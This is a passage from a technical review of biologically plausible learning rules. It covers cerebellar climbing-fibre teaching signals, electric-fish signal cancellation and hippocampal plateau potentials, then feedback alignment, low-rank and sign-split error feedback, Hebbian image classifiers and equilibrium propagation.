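Here c_i is the firing rate of the climbing fibre to Purkinje cell i, and c₀ is the rate at which strengthening and weakening balance. This is the delta rule if c_i rises above c₀ in proportion to how far the cell's output exceeds its target, and falls below c₀ in proportion to any shortfall. Real synapses fit the rule less neatly, because strengthening can occur with or without climbing-fibre signals, as Zang and De Schutter (2019) note in *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*.

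The clearest evidence that climbing fibres carry a teaching signal comes from eyeblink conditioning. An animal sees a light shortly before a puff of air hits its eye, and after many repetitions it closes the eye in time for the puff. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, replaced the puff with laser stimulation of climbing fibres that they had made light-sensitive. Mice learned to blink at the light although the stimulation itself caused little or no blinking. When the researchers lengthened the interval between light and stimulation from 300 to 500 milliseconds, the mice learned to blink later. Silencing the climbing fibres at precise times completely blocked learning. In some mice, the light-sensitive protein alone made complex spikes slightly less likely, which was enough to prevent learning from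 a real air puff.

These experiments also tested the rival theory that changes in simple spikes provide the teaching signal. Direct stimulation of Purkinje cells could replace the air puff. But the learned blinks were timed to the start of the stimulation, no matter whether the simple-spike rate rose or fell at that moment or when the stimulation itself caused a blink. Silva and colleagues conclude that complex-spike events are the essential signal. However, eyeblink conditioning is an easy case of credit assignment, because all the Purkinje cells involved can use roughly the same teaching signal.

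The strengths of the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells provide indirect evidence of error-correcting storage. Anatomical studies suggest that about half of the nearby parallel fibres contact a given Purkinje cell, but recordings from rat tissue found a measurable response in only about a tenth of the pairs of granule cells and Purkinje cells. Roughly 80% of the synapses are therefore silent. Brunel and colleagues explain this with Elizabeth Gardner's method for calculating storage capacity, restricted to excitatory weights. In their model, half of the weights are exactly zero at maximum capacity, and the fraction rises if the memories must withstand noise. The full predicted distribution of weights also fits the recordings, but the fit involves adjustable parameters and does not show which learning rule produced the weights.

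### The sign and size of climbing-fibre signals

Recordings during movement often show error signals that depend on the direction of the error. In *Purkinje cells of the cerebellum control deceleration of tongue movements*, animals licked food from tubes and missed on about 15% of attempts. Climbing-fibre firing rates rose sharply when the tongue hit the edge of a tube and fell when it entered correctly. *Dual STDP processes at Purkinje cells contribute to distinct improvements* summarises similar evidence from monkeys making rapid eye movements to targets on a screen. The experimenters grouped Purkinje cells by the direction of error that most affected their complex spikes. Complex spikes after a missed target changed the simple spikes on later attempts and reduced the error.

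Climbing fibres fire at only 0 to 3 spikes a second, so a decrease in their rate is a noisy signal. At an average of one spike per second, a 200-millisecond window contains no spike about 80% of the time, so even total suppression would usually look no different from normal activity. To use the decrease, a synapse would have to average over many attempts, or the circuit would have to average over many cells.

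Zang and De Schutter argue against the older view of climbing fibres as binary teachers, whose all-or-none spikes seem unable to convey the size of an error. The Purkinje cell's response to a climbing-fibre spike varies, and *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* cites experiments, mostly in isolated tissue, in which this variation changed how effectively the spike induced plasticity. Brunel and colleagues cite work by Yang and Lisberger in which both plasticity and motor learning depended on the duration of the complex spike. This would make the signal graded, but the calculation above suggests that sign and independence matter more.

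The most troublesome evidence concerns the sign of the teaching signal. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that in some tasks that rodents learned through reward, climbing fibres responded in the same way to surprising outcomes whether they were good or bad. Such a signal cannot determine whether a synapse should strengthen or weaken. Other climbing fibres responded to predicted, unexpected or omitted rewards. The size of these effects may depend on the region. *Organization of reward and movement signals in the basal ganglia and cerebellum* found that rewards had a significant but small effect on complex spikes in the vermis, the middle strip of the cerebellum. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* lists many studies that found no error signal in climbing fibres. For example, some fibres change their firing with head and eye movements in the dark, when no image can slip across the retina.

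Climbing fibres are not fully independent either. Marr assumed one olive cell per Purkinje cell, with few exceptions. Brunel and colleagues give about seven Purkinje cells per olive cell, and their totals for humans (15 million Purkinje cells and one million olive cells) imply about fifteen. Albus already knew of cell counts that suggested fifteen branches per fibre. Purkinje cells that share a fibre could still learn well if they contribute to the same part of a movement.

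In an animal, another circuit has to work out what each olive cell should signal. For eye movements this is simple, because the slip of the image across the retina indicates which way the eye missed. Brunel and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for complex movements that require different Purkinje cells to change in different ways. They describe one possible solution, by Bouvier and colleagues, in which a climbing fibre first fires at random and slightly alters the movement. If the alteration makes the movement worse, a second complex spike follows and the active synapses weaken. If no second spike follows, they strengthen. Tests in isolated tissue produced the predicted weight changes for all four combinations of spikes, but nobody has shown that animals learn this way.

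Other synapses in the cerebellum also change, contrary to Marr's prediction. Miles and Lisberger proposed that learning begins at the parallel-fibre synapses and later moves to the cerebellar nuclei. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* also cites several cases of cerebellar learning without climbing-fibre input. The delta rule therefore describes one set of synapses well in some tasks, but it is an incomplete theory of the cerebellum.

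### An electric fish that cancels its own signal

Mormyrid fish detect prey by the weak electric fields that all animals produce. They also emit strong electric pulses, which leave the receptors for weak fields ringing for about 200 milliseconds, according to *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*. The fish's electrosensory lobe, which is built much like the cerebellum, learns to cancel this interference. It receives the sensory signal and a copy of the command that triggers each pulse. Granule cells spread the copy out in time, and plastic synapses turn it into a negative image of the response to the pulse. Adding this negative image to the sensory signal leaves what the fish did not cause, such as the field of its prey.

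The synapses learn with an anti-Hebbian rule. In the experiments that *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes, an input that arrived just before the receiving cell's broad spike (a slow spike in the dendrites) weakened, and one that arrived after it strengthened. On average, with b_i for the rate of broad spikes and b₀ for the rate at which the changes balance, the rule is approximately

Δw_ij = −η (b_i − b₀) r_j

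This is the Hebbian threshold rule with its sign reversed, and also the delta rule for a neuron whose target is always b₀. A neuron's activity is usually a poor guide to its error, but here the target never changes, so activity above b₀ is the error and no outside teaching signal is needed. Prey signals have no fixed relation to the pulse command, so the weight changes they cause tend to average out and the circuit does not learn to cancel them.

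Most of this learning happens in a hidden layer of medium ganglion (MG) cells, which inhibit the output cells. MG cells receive about 90% of the granule-cell synapses in the lobe. Each MG cell receives about 20,000 of these synapses, compared with about 5,000 for each output cell. This is a problem because an MG cell that perfectly cancelled its own response would have no negative image left to pass on.

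Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019) found in *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* that MG cells solve it with two kinds of spike. Broad spikes occur about once a second and drive plasticity. Narrow spikes arise in the axon, occur about 50 times a second and carry the cell's output, but don't cause plasticity. The researchers paralysed the fish, which stopped the pulses but not the commands, and delivered an artificial pulse 4.5 milliseconds after each command. After more than an hour, the responses of output cells and broad spikes had largely disappeared, but the narrow-spike responses were still strong.

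The explanation is that one sensory input affects only the broad spikes, while the granule-cell input affects both kinds equally. Call these inputs I_BS and I_gran, and let I_both be the sensory input that both kinds share. Learning holds the total drive to broad spikes at a constant C:

I_both + I_BS + I_gran = C

so the drive to narrow spikes is

I_both + I_gran = C − I_BS

With C = 10, I_both = 1 and I_BS = 4, learning brings I_gran to 5. The broad spikes then receive the constant 10, while the narrow spikes receive 6. This is lower than the constant by exactly I_BS, so the narrow spikes transmit a negative image of an input that does not affect them directly. In the recordings, the sensory responses of the two kinds of spike were no more similar within a cell than between randomly paired cells, but the changes caused by learning were correlated.

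This hidden layer gets no feedback from the output error, so the negative image reaches the right output cells only if the wiring is correct. Sensory input excites some output cells and inhibits others, and it increases broad spikes in some MG cells and reduces them in others. MG cells whose broad spikes decrease learn to fire more narrow spikes, and the added inhibition can cancel excitation in an output cell. MG cells whose broad spikes increase learn to fire fewer narrow spikes, which can cancel inhibition. Muller and colleagues traced the axons of 14 MG cells and found that the two types ended in different layers, each at the depth of the output cells that needed its signal. Sorting the cells by axon shape alone reproduced the two types exactly.

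They also tested the hidden layer's contribution. During four minutes of pairing, they injected current into an output cell to offset its sensory input and so prevent plasticity at its own synapses. The cell still acquired a negative image, which must have come from the MG cells. They estimate that the MG cells contributed about 1 millivolt, against an original sensory response of 1.5 millivolts. Wiring can determine the sign of each hidden neuron's error but not its size, and the output cells' own granule-cell synapses may correct the remaining error. The scheme also relies on every output cell having the same task, which is to remove whatever the pulse command predicts. It would not work if the output cells required different contributions from a hidden neuron on different occasions.

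A wiring map of the lobe, published in *Nature* in September 2026, shows another division of labour. *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. The fast cells adapt sooner, but random noise more easily distorts what they learn. Programmers face the same trade-off when they choose a learning rate.

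### Plateau potentials in the hippocampus

Many neurons in area CA1 of the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. They receive input from area CA3, where many neurons are also place cells, and from the entorhinal cortex, which connects to their most distant dendrites. Strong entorhinal input can trigger a plateau potential, a long-lasting calcium signal in the dendrites. The plateau causes behavioural-timescale plasticity, which changes the synapses from CA3.

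One plateau can be enough to create a place field, the area in which a place cell fires. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes experiments in which researchers triggered a plateau by injecting current into a CA1 neuron while a mouse ran on a treadmill. Afterwards the neuron fired at locations the mouse had passed within a few seconds before or after the plateau. Ordinary spike-timing-dependent plasticity, by contrast, needs repeated pairings within tens of milliseconds. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers half a metre in two seconds, but only half a centimetre in 20 milliseconds.

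The CA1 neuron does not have to fire for its synapses to change. According to *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, inputs too weak to trigger a spike strengthen if a plateau follows several hundred milliseconds later, while a plateau without such inputs changes nothing. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model the long window with eligibility traces, temporary marks that activity leaves at a synapse and that fade over seconds. A plateau converts the marks into lasting changes. The general form is

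Δw_ij = p_i F(q_j, w_ij)

where p_i is 1 if neuron i has a plateau and 0 otherwise, and q_j is the trace of input j.

A plateau strengthens weak synapses and weakens strong ones, so the change depends on the current weight w_ij. This was unexpected, because plateaus near an existing place field caused less strengthening and more weakening, which suggested that the neuron's own activity limited the change, as in an error-correcting rule. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* tested this explanation by changing the voltage of place cells, and the results, together with a model, pointed to the current weights instead. A second plateau close to an existing field can therefore move the field to the new location, while one far away adds another field.

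A plateau is a teaching signal because it determines which neuron learns and when, independently of that neuron's output. It is much less clear whether a plateau contains an error. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* treats plateaus as random events, independent of the neuron's firing, and shows that they can still store memories in one attempt. Random plateaus assign each neuron an arbitrary pattern to respond to, much as an outside input does in a Hopfield network, and would not follow the gradient of any particular task. But *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that plateaus are not always random, since they occur during exploration of new places and where a location carries information that the animal needs for a task. Researchers have not agreed on what CA1 is supposed to produce, and without that target they cannot compare the effect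 of plateaus with the gradient.

### Teaching signals and the wiring they need

| Circuit | Teaching event | Independent signals per neuron | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Complex spike | About 1/7, or 1/15 from human cell counts | A separate nucleus with a fibre to each Purkinje cell |
| Electrosensory lobe | Broad spike | One, generated within each MG cell | Sensory input that selectively affects dendritic spikes, and matched connections to output cells |
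| Hippocampal area CA1 | Plateau potential | Up to one | Entorhinal input to distant dendrites |

In each circuit, one dendritic event can provide the teaching signal for thousands of synapses, which is all the delta rule requires. The cerebellum has the most specialised wiring, with an extra population of neurons whose main effect is to supply this signal. This makes it flexible, because the olive can in principle relay an error from anywhere in the brain. The fish needs no separate teaching fibre, but only because its target is constant. The hippocampal signal can come from another region and works after a single event, but it has no known counterpart to the subtraction in T_i − r_i.

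Muller and colleagues note that theorists have proposed that neurons in the neocortex similarly separate teaching signals in their dendrites from output through their axons. Many neocortical neurons are several synapses away from any movement or sensory error, and a dendrite that can receive a teaching signal is of little use until some circuit computes that signal.

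## Carrying errors back to hidden layers

Without a teaching signal for the hidden neurons, their synapses can still follow a Hebbian rule while the output neurons learn from their own targets by the delta rule. Baldi and Sadowski call this arrangement deep local learning and argue that in general it cannot find the best weights for a task.

### Hidden weights that ignore the task

The argument starts from the slope for a hidden weight, averaged over M training examples:

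∂L/∂w_ij = −(1/M) Σ_t e_i(t) r_j(t)

Here e_i(t) is the error that backpropagation assigns to hidden neuron i on example t, and it depends on the targets. All these averages are zero at a minimum of the loss, so the hidden weights there generally depend on the targets too. A local rule without a teaching signal can use only the activity of the hidden neurons and their inputs. In a feedforward network that activity does not depend on the targets, so the rule produces the same hidden weights for every task.

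A small test makes this plain. Let two inputs vary independently, x_1 taking the values −2 and 2 and x_2 the values −1 and 1 (both measured from their averages). They feed one hidden neuron, which feeds one output neuron. Under Oja's rule the hidden neuron comes to follow the combination of inputs that varies most, so its two weights settle at 1 and 0. The output weight then learns by the delta rule. Now keep the inputs and change the targets:

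| Target | Hidden weights under Oja's rule | Remaining loss | Slope for the second hidden weight | Hidden weights that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1, 1 |
| x_1 − x_2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1, −1 |

The two tasks need opposite changes to the second weight, and Oja's rule makes neither change. Reversing the sign of every target would not cause a problem, because the output weight could change sign to compensate. A second hidden neuron that followed x_2 would solve both tasks, so how much Oja's rule hurts performance depends on how much of the input the hidden layer has to leave out.

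Baldi and Sadowski say that their result holds "in most cases" and that a physicist would accept the proof but a mathematician would want it tighter. The exceptions include training sets so small that the output layer can fit them with random hidden weights. Success on small problems can mislead in the same way, and Baldi and Sadowski warn that it raises false hopes for larger tasks. A single neuron trained by local rules learned 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, and a stack of two layers learned all 16. With three inputs, the single neuron learned 104 of the 256 functions and the two-layer stack learned all of them. They counted a function as learned if any one of several random starts succeeded.

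### The learning channel

A network that reaches a minimum must therefore contain a physical pathway that carries information about the targets to the hidden synapses. Baldi and Sadowski call this pathway the learning channel. It could run backwards along the forward connections, perhaps as a slow chemical signal, or use separate feedback connections. It needs to carry only one number per hidden neuron, the error e_i. Adding e_i to the neuron's current activity gives the neuron a target, and the delta rule can then adjust its incoming weights to move its activity toward that target.

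They compare learning methods by how many bits of information about the gradient reach each weight, and how many operations per weight this takes. The table applies their formulas to a network with a million weights and 2,000 neurons, with 32 bits for each number:

| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights at random, note whether the loss fell | 0.000001 | 1 | about 0.001 |
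| Try 100 such changes, measure the loss each time | 0.003 | 100 | about 0.01 |
| Change one weight at a time, note whether the loss fell | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.69 |
| Change one neuron's activity at a time, measure the loss | 32 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Change one weight at a time, measure the loss | 32 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Backpropagation | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.69 is based on the assumption that the slopes follow a bell curve. Backpropagation delivers the most bits per operation, and Baldi and Sadowski prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The first row is the simplest case of learning from a single reward, which uses very little of the available information.

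However, the number of bits is a poor guide to how well a network learns. One bit per weight, which gives only the sign of the slope, yields more than two thirds of the best possible alignment. The cost column also assumes a digital computer, on which sending a signal backwards takes no more work than sending it forwards.

### Weight transport and signed errors

The backward signal is the difficult part for neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons, A and B, receive one input with a constant rate of 1 and connect to one output neuron. The input weights start at zero, the output weights are 0.3 from A and −0.2 from B, and the target is 1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. Backpropagation multiplies this error by each output weight, which gives A an error of 0.3 and B an error of −0.2, so A should fire more and B less.

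A feedback fibre from the output to A would need a synapse of strength 0.3, and the one to B a synapse of strength −0.2. These synapses are on different cells from the forward ones, and the strengths of the forward synapses can't be determined from anything present at them. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. Copying the weights once would not solve it, because the forward weights keep changing. Baldi, Sadowski and Lu (2016) point out in *Learning in the Machine* that the feedback weights have to match the forward weights throughout learning, not only during early development.

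B's error is also negative, but a firing rate cannot be negative. If the output had been too high instead of too low, both errors would have changed sign. The same feedback neuron would then have had to excite its targets in one case and inhibit them in the other, which Dale's law rules out.

### Random feedback

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) showed in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* that the copies are unnecessary. They replaced the copies with fixed random numbers, a method they named feedback alignment. The hidden neurons' changes still lower the loss as long as the random feedback signal lies, on average, within 90 degrees of the signal that backpropagation would send.

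At first it may not. Let the feedback weights in the example be 1 to A and 2 to B. Both neurons receive a positive signal, which is wrong for B, and the alignment with backpropagation's errors is −0.12. With η = 0.2, training then proceeds as follows:

| Before step | Output | Output weight from A | Output weight from B | Alignment of the feedback with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
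| 2 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.12 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The first step makes the output slightly worse, but it also makes B twice as active as A, the same ratio as the feedback weights. The delta rule adds a multiple of the hidden activity to the output weights, so they drift towards the ratio 1 to 2 as well. The feedback signal was arbitrary at first, but it becomes informative as the output weights adapt to the feedback weights.

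For very small steps the relation is exact. If w_A and w_B are the input weights, v_A and v_B the output weights, and b_A and b_B the feedback weights, then

b_A v_A + b_B v_B = ½ (w_A² + w_B²) − 0.1

The left side has the same sign as the alignment. It starts at −0.1 and becomes positive as the input weights grow. Large initial input weights would make the constant more negative, which can prevent the alignment from ever becoming positive. Lillicrap and colleagues found a region of starting points with this problem in an even smaller network and avoided it by starting near zero. They also derived the matrix form of this relation for linear networks of any size.

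On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons misclassified 2.1% of test images after training with feedback alignment and 2.4% after backpropagation. Feedback alignment still achieved an error rate of 2.4% with a random half of the hidden-to-output weights and half of the feedback weights removed. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, simplified the wiring further by sending the output error straight to every hidden layer, and trained very deep networks to zero error on their training examples. It is less clear why feedback alignment works. *Random feedback weights* attributes the method's success to alignment, but *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) finds that in two-layer networks the weights align with the feedback only if training includes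 regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

Fixed random feedback performed poorly on harder images. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) collected earlier results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Feedback alignment had reached 71.8% accuracy. Nøkland's direct version had reached 70.5%, but 71.5% when the convolutional layers kept their random initial weights, so training those layers with direct random feedback did not improve accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the two methods scored 6.9% and 6.2% respectively. A network of Journé and colleagues' own design scored 14.0% when only the classifier on top was trained.

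Those figures date from 2018 to 2021 and apply to feedback weights that never change. In 1994, Kolen and Pollack proposed training the feedback weights too. Each feedback weight receives the same change as its forward partner, and both decay by a small fraction λ at every step. The shared change leaves the difference between them unaltered, and the decay multiplies that difference by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.001, less than 1% of the initial mismatch is left after 5,000 steps. Neither synapse's update depends on the other's strength, because the shared change is the product of hidden activity and the next layer's error, and both synapses connect the places where these two signals arise.

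### How many error signals a layer needs

Even when the feedback weights match the forward weights, backpropagation sends a separate error to every hidden neuron. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, asked how many independent error signals a layer needs. They used one matrix, P, to compress the next layer's errors into r numbers and another, Q, to distribute them to all the hidden neurons. The combined feedback matrix QP has rank at most r, and they could vary r without narrowing the forward path.

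Compressing the errors with a fixed random P fails. If P adds the errors of two output neurons, errors of +1 and −1 cancel, and the hidden layer receives no signal even though both outputs are wrong. With 64 outputs and r = 8, the hidden layer stops changing once eight combinations of errors reach zero, even if the other 56 do not. Hanut and Kadmon found this in a linear network with 128 inputs and 64 hidden neurons. Training Q alone, using Kolen and Pollack's approach, was not enough, and the network reached the right solution only when P was trained too.

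Let h_i be the activity of hidden neuron i, δ_j the error of neuron j in the next layer, and z_k the k-th compressed error, z_k = Σ_j P_kj δ_j. The two rules are

ΔQ_ik = η h_i z_k − λ Q_ik

ΔP_kj = η z_k (δ_j − Σ_l z_l P_lj) − λ P_kj

The first is a product of two activities with a decay term. The second is Oja's rule extended to several neurons, and it turns P towards the r directions in which the errors vary most, so that compression discards as little as possible. At the output layer, P learns from the targets instead of the errors. Hanut and Kadmon describe both rules as local, but the term fits the second only loosely, because its sum runs over all r compressed signals and so needs more than the activity of two neurons whenever r exceeds 1.

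Accuracy matched that of backpropagation once the number of error signals, r, equalled the number of classes. With r = 10, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons reached this accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, whether the restriction applied to one layer or all of them. The earliest layers needed fewer than ten signals. The same held in tests with 50, 75 and 100 classes from the related CIFAR-100 set, where r had to reach the number of classes. Sending the compressed error directly from the output to every layer worked as well.

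This is expected in the last hidden layer, and in any layer of a linear network, because the number of outputs limits the number of independent errors. But Hanut and Kadmon's neurons are silent when their total input is negative, and a silent neuron passes no error back. Different neurons are silent for different images, so the errors in earlier layers can span far more than ten dimensions across a training set. The evidence that ten dimensions are enough in those layers is experimental.

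The forward pass still required full-width layers. Networks with 64 neurons per layer and unrestricted feedback did much worse than networks with 512 neurons per layer and restricted feedback. For r = 10, P and Q together have 10,240 weights, compared with 262,144 forward weights between two layers of 512 neurons.

Convolutional networks, on which fixed random feedback had failed, also trained well. Accuracy barely changed when Hanut and Kadmon cut the feedback rank of every block to a half or a quarter of its width. It dropped noticeably at an eighth, where the narrowest layer received eight signals for ten classes. A vision transformer, an architecture that lets every part of an image influence every other, matched backpropagation with r = 10 and slightly exceeded it in some runs.

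This makes a learning channel much easier to fit into a brain, since a few feedback fibres with many branches could serve a large population of neurons. Other difficulties remain. The errors in these simulations are signed numbers, the standard optimizer Adam rescales each weight's step, and the required rank grows with the number of classes, which was at most 100 in these tests.

### Positive and negative feedback streams

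In August 2026 a scheme appeared that handles the signs. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, represent every signed quantity by a pair of neurons that cannot fire below zero. The basic circuit takes two inputs, x_1 and x_2. Each excites one output neuron and, through an inhibitory neuron, suppresses the other. With all strengths equal to 1 and a threshold θ, the outputs are

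on = max(x_1 − x_2 − θ, 0)

off = max(x_2 − x_1 − θ, 0)

With x_1 = 5, x_2 = 3 and θ = 0, the "on" neuron fires at 2 and the "off" neuron is silent. If the inputs are swapped, the "off" neuron fires at 2 and the "on" neuron is silent. All connections between layers are excitatory, and inhibitory neurons inside each circuit perform the subtraction.

Feedback travels in two parallel streams. Activity p_i in one stream strengthens the synapses onto neuron i, and activity n_i in the other weakens them:

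Δw_ij = η (p_i − n_i) r_j

Neuron B in the earlier example, which needed an error of −0.2, could receive 0.3 from the positive stream and 0.5 from the negative one. Abel and Ullman prove that the difference between the streams equals backpropagation's error in every layer if the feedback weights equal the forward weights. Both streams pass through the same weights, and lateral connections block both wherever the corresponding forward neuron is silent, so their difference at any layer is the same as if a single signed error had been sent back. Abel and Ullman call the rule Hebbian, although its postsynaptic factor is a teaching signal rather than the neuron's own activity.

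The proof assumes away weight transport, and the simulations show what that costs. The figures below are test accuracies for networks with two hidden layers:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on the paired circuits | 97.8% | 88.1% | 56.4% |
| Two streams, feedback equal to forward weights | 97.8% | 88.1% | 56.5% |
| Two streams, nearly equal at the start | 97.8% | 87.9% | 56.4% |
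| Two streams, unrelated at the start | 95.2% | 79.5% | 41.7% |

Forward and feedback synapses receive the same changes, so they stay matched if they start matched. Without decay, equal changes don't reduce an existing mismatch, so a brain using this scheme would need some other process, during development or later, to bring the two pathways close together.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a convolutional version with matched weights reached 42.3% accuracy. Ordinary networks trained by backpropagation reached 35.6% with the same number of units and 37.1% with twice as many channels, which equalises the neuron count in the forward path. The advantage seems to come from the paired representation and probably not from the learning rule, which gave the same results as backpropagation when both trained the paired circuits. The paired representation requires many neurons, because each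 forward pair needs four feedback channels. Abel and Ullman note an estimate that the primate cortex has about twice as many top-down as bottom-up connections.

### Hebbian image classifiers in 2026

All the methods since the learning channel deliver some form of error to the hidden layers. Another line of research sends them no error and tries to make Hebbian layers trained without labels good enough. Baldi and Sadowski wrote that every such scheme they had tried failed on MNIST, but later networks of this kind have done better.

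The best known is SoftHebb, by Journé and colleagues. Its neurons compete, so that each one's output y_i is a share of a fixed total, and the weights follow a relative of Oja's rule:

Δw_ij = η y_i (r_j − u_i w_ij)

where u_i is the neuron's total input before competition. For every neuron except the most active one, the change has the opposite sign, which pushes the neurons to respond to different features. The layers learn one after another in a single pass through the images, without labels. Gradient descent then trains a final linear classifier on labelled images.

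Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the same design to stricter competition, in which only the winning neuron learns, and added inhibition between neighbouring neurons. Their final classifier also learns from labels by gradient descent.

Loverich removed the gradient-trained layer in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (November 2026). Every neuron in every learned layer belongs to one class, and the network's output is the class whose neurons are most active. If the output is wrong, or right by too small a margin, synapses onto neurons of the correct class change in the direction of the Hebbian product, and synapses onto neurons of the strongest wrong class change in the opposite direction. Labels therefore guide learning in every layer, but the signal carries very little information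 because all neurons in a class share one of three values (strengthen, weaken or do nothing).

| Network | Benchmark | Hebbian | Backpropagation, same architecture | Labels in hidden layers | Gradient-trained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | MNIST | 99.4% | 99.5% | No | Yes |
| SoftHebb | CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 84.0% | No | Yes |
| SoftHebb | STL-10 | 76.2% | 74.5% | No | Yes |
| SoftHebb | ImageNette | 81.0% | 85.3% | No | Yes |
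| SoftHebb | ImageNet | 27.3% | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 75.2% | No | Yes |
| Loverich | MNIST | 98.1% | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Loverich | CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | Not reported | Yes | No |

ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. SoftHebb beat backpropagation on STL-10 because that dataset has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which a label-free rule can use. The tie at 75.2% came after only 20 passes through the training images. Backpropagation reached 84.0% on the design that Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón adapted, so longer training might well have broken the tie.

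Much of the accuracy in such networks comes from the architecture and the final classifier. With a single convolutional layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.9% with random weights, 71.1% with SoftHebb and 72.4% with backpropagation. Hebbian learning thus closed most of the gap between random weights and backpropagation, but that gap was only 8.5 points. Without convolution, SoftHebb reached only 43.9% with one fully connected hidden layer, against 55.7% for backpropagation, and adding a second layer lowered its accuracy to 32.9%.

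These results are compatible with Baldi and Sadowski's argument, which rules out finding the best hidden weights but not finding useful ones. A layer that has no information about the task must keep whatever might turn out to matter, so each SoftHebb layer has four times as many convolutional neurons as the one before. The ImageNet version starts with 48 and has 12,288 in its fifth hidden layer, so a sixth would need 49,152. Networks trained by backpropagation do not need to multiply their neurons at every layer, and one with 152 layers had already reached 99.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020.

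## Learning from the difference between two Hebbian phases

A hidden neuron can also receive its error through ordinary activity, without a separate error signal, if the network has feedback connections and runs in two phases. In the free phase, the input arrives and the neurons influence one another until their rates stop changing, which gives the network's own answer at the output. In the nudged phase, an extra input pulls the output neurons towards the target, and feedback connections spread the effect to the hidden neurons. Each synapse strengthens by the product of its two neurons' rates in the nudged phase and weakens by their product in the free phase. The first change is Hebbian, and the second is Hebbian with its sign reversed. Under the right conditions, the difference between the two products follows the gradient, although neither product does so alone.

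### From Boltzmann machines to a gentle nudge

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer first used the subtraction to improve memory, in unlearning. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used a similar subtraction to train hidden neurons in the Boltzmann machine, a noisy version of the Hopfield network in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Each weight rises with the average product of its two neurons' states while the training data fix the inputs and outputs, and falls with the average product while the outputs are free to change. The states are random, so estimating each average takes many samples.

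*Contrastive Hebbian Learning in the Continuous Hopfield Model* (Movellan, 1990) showed that the noise is unnecessary. Contrastive Hebbian learning compares two settled states of the network, one in which the outputs are free and one in which they are clamped, or held exactly at their targets. The rule reduces the energy of the clamped state minus that of the free state. If the network has only one energy minimum, this difference is zero when the outputs are right and positive otherwise. If it has several, the two phases can end in different minima. The clamped state may then have the lower energy, in which case learning usually deteriorates. Movellan reduced this risk by running the free phase first and then clamping the outputs without resetting the hidden neurons, but the network still sometimes suddenly and temporarily lost what it had learned.

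Xie and Seung (2003), in *Equivalence of Backpropagation and Contrastive Hebbian Learning in a Layered Network*, found a case in which the method matches backpropagation. They gave every forward connection a feedback connection γ times as strong, with γ much smaller than 1. If the output neurons are linear, clamping them shifts each hidden neuron's activity by its backpropagation error, multiplied by γ once for each layer back from the output. With γ = 0.05, a neuron three layers before the output shifts by 1/8,000 of its error, so its synapses need a learning rate 8,000 times as high. In a small test on handwritten digits, the learning curves closely followed backpropagation's at γ = 0.05 and 0.1 but not at 0.5.

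Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, kept the feedback connections at full strength and weakened the teaching instead. In the nudged phase, each output neuron receives an extra input β(T_i − r_i), where β is a small number. The rule is

Δw_ij = (η/β) (r_i^β r_j^β − r_i^0 r_j^0)

where the superscripts mark the nudged and free states. Since a small nudge moves the network only slightly, both phases stay in the same energy minimum, which avoids Movellan's problem.

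### How settling produces an error signal

Suppose that the nudge moves each rate from r_i to r_i + βd_i. The difference between the two products, divided by β, is then

[(r_i + βd_i)(r_j + βd_j) − r_i r_j] / β = d_i r_j + r_i d_j + βd_i d_j

The last term vanishes as β shrinks. The ordinary Hebbian product r_i r_j cancels, and the postsynaptic factor in the first term is d_i, which measures how strongly the output error moves neuron i. The second term belongs to the synapse in the opposite direction and appears because the two synapses between a pair of neurons must have the same weight.

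To see why this is the gradient, take neurons whose rates equal their total input. With symmetric weights, they settle at a minimum of the energy

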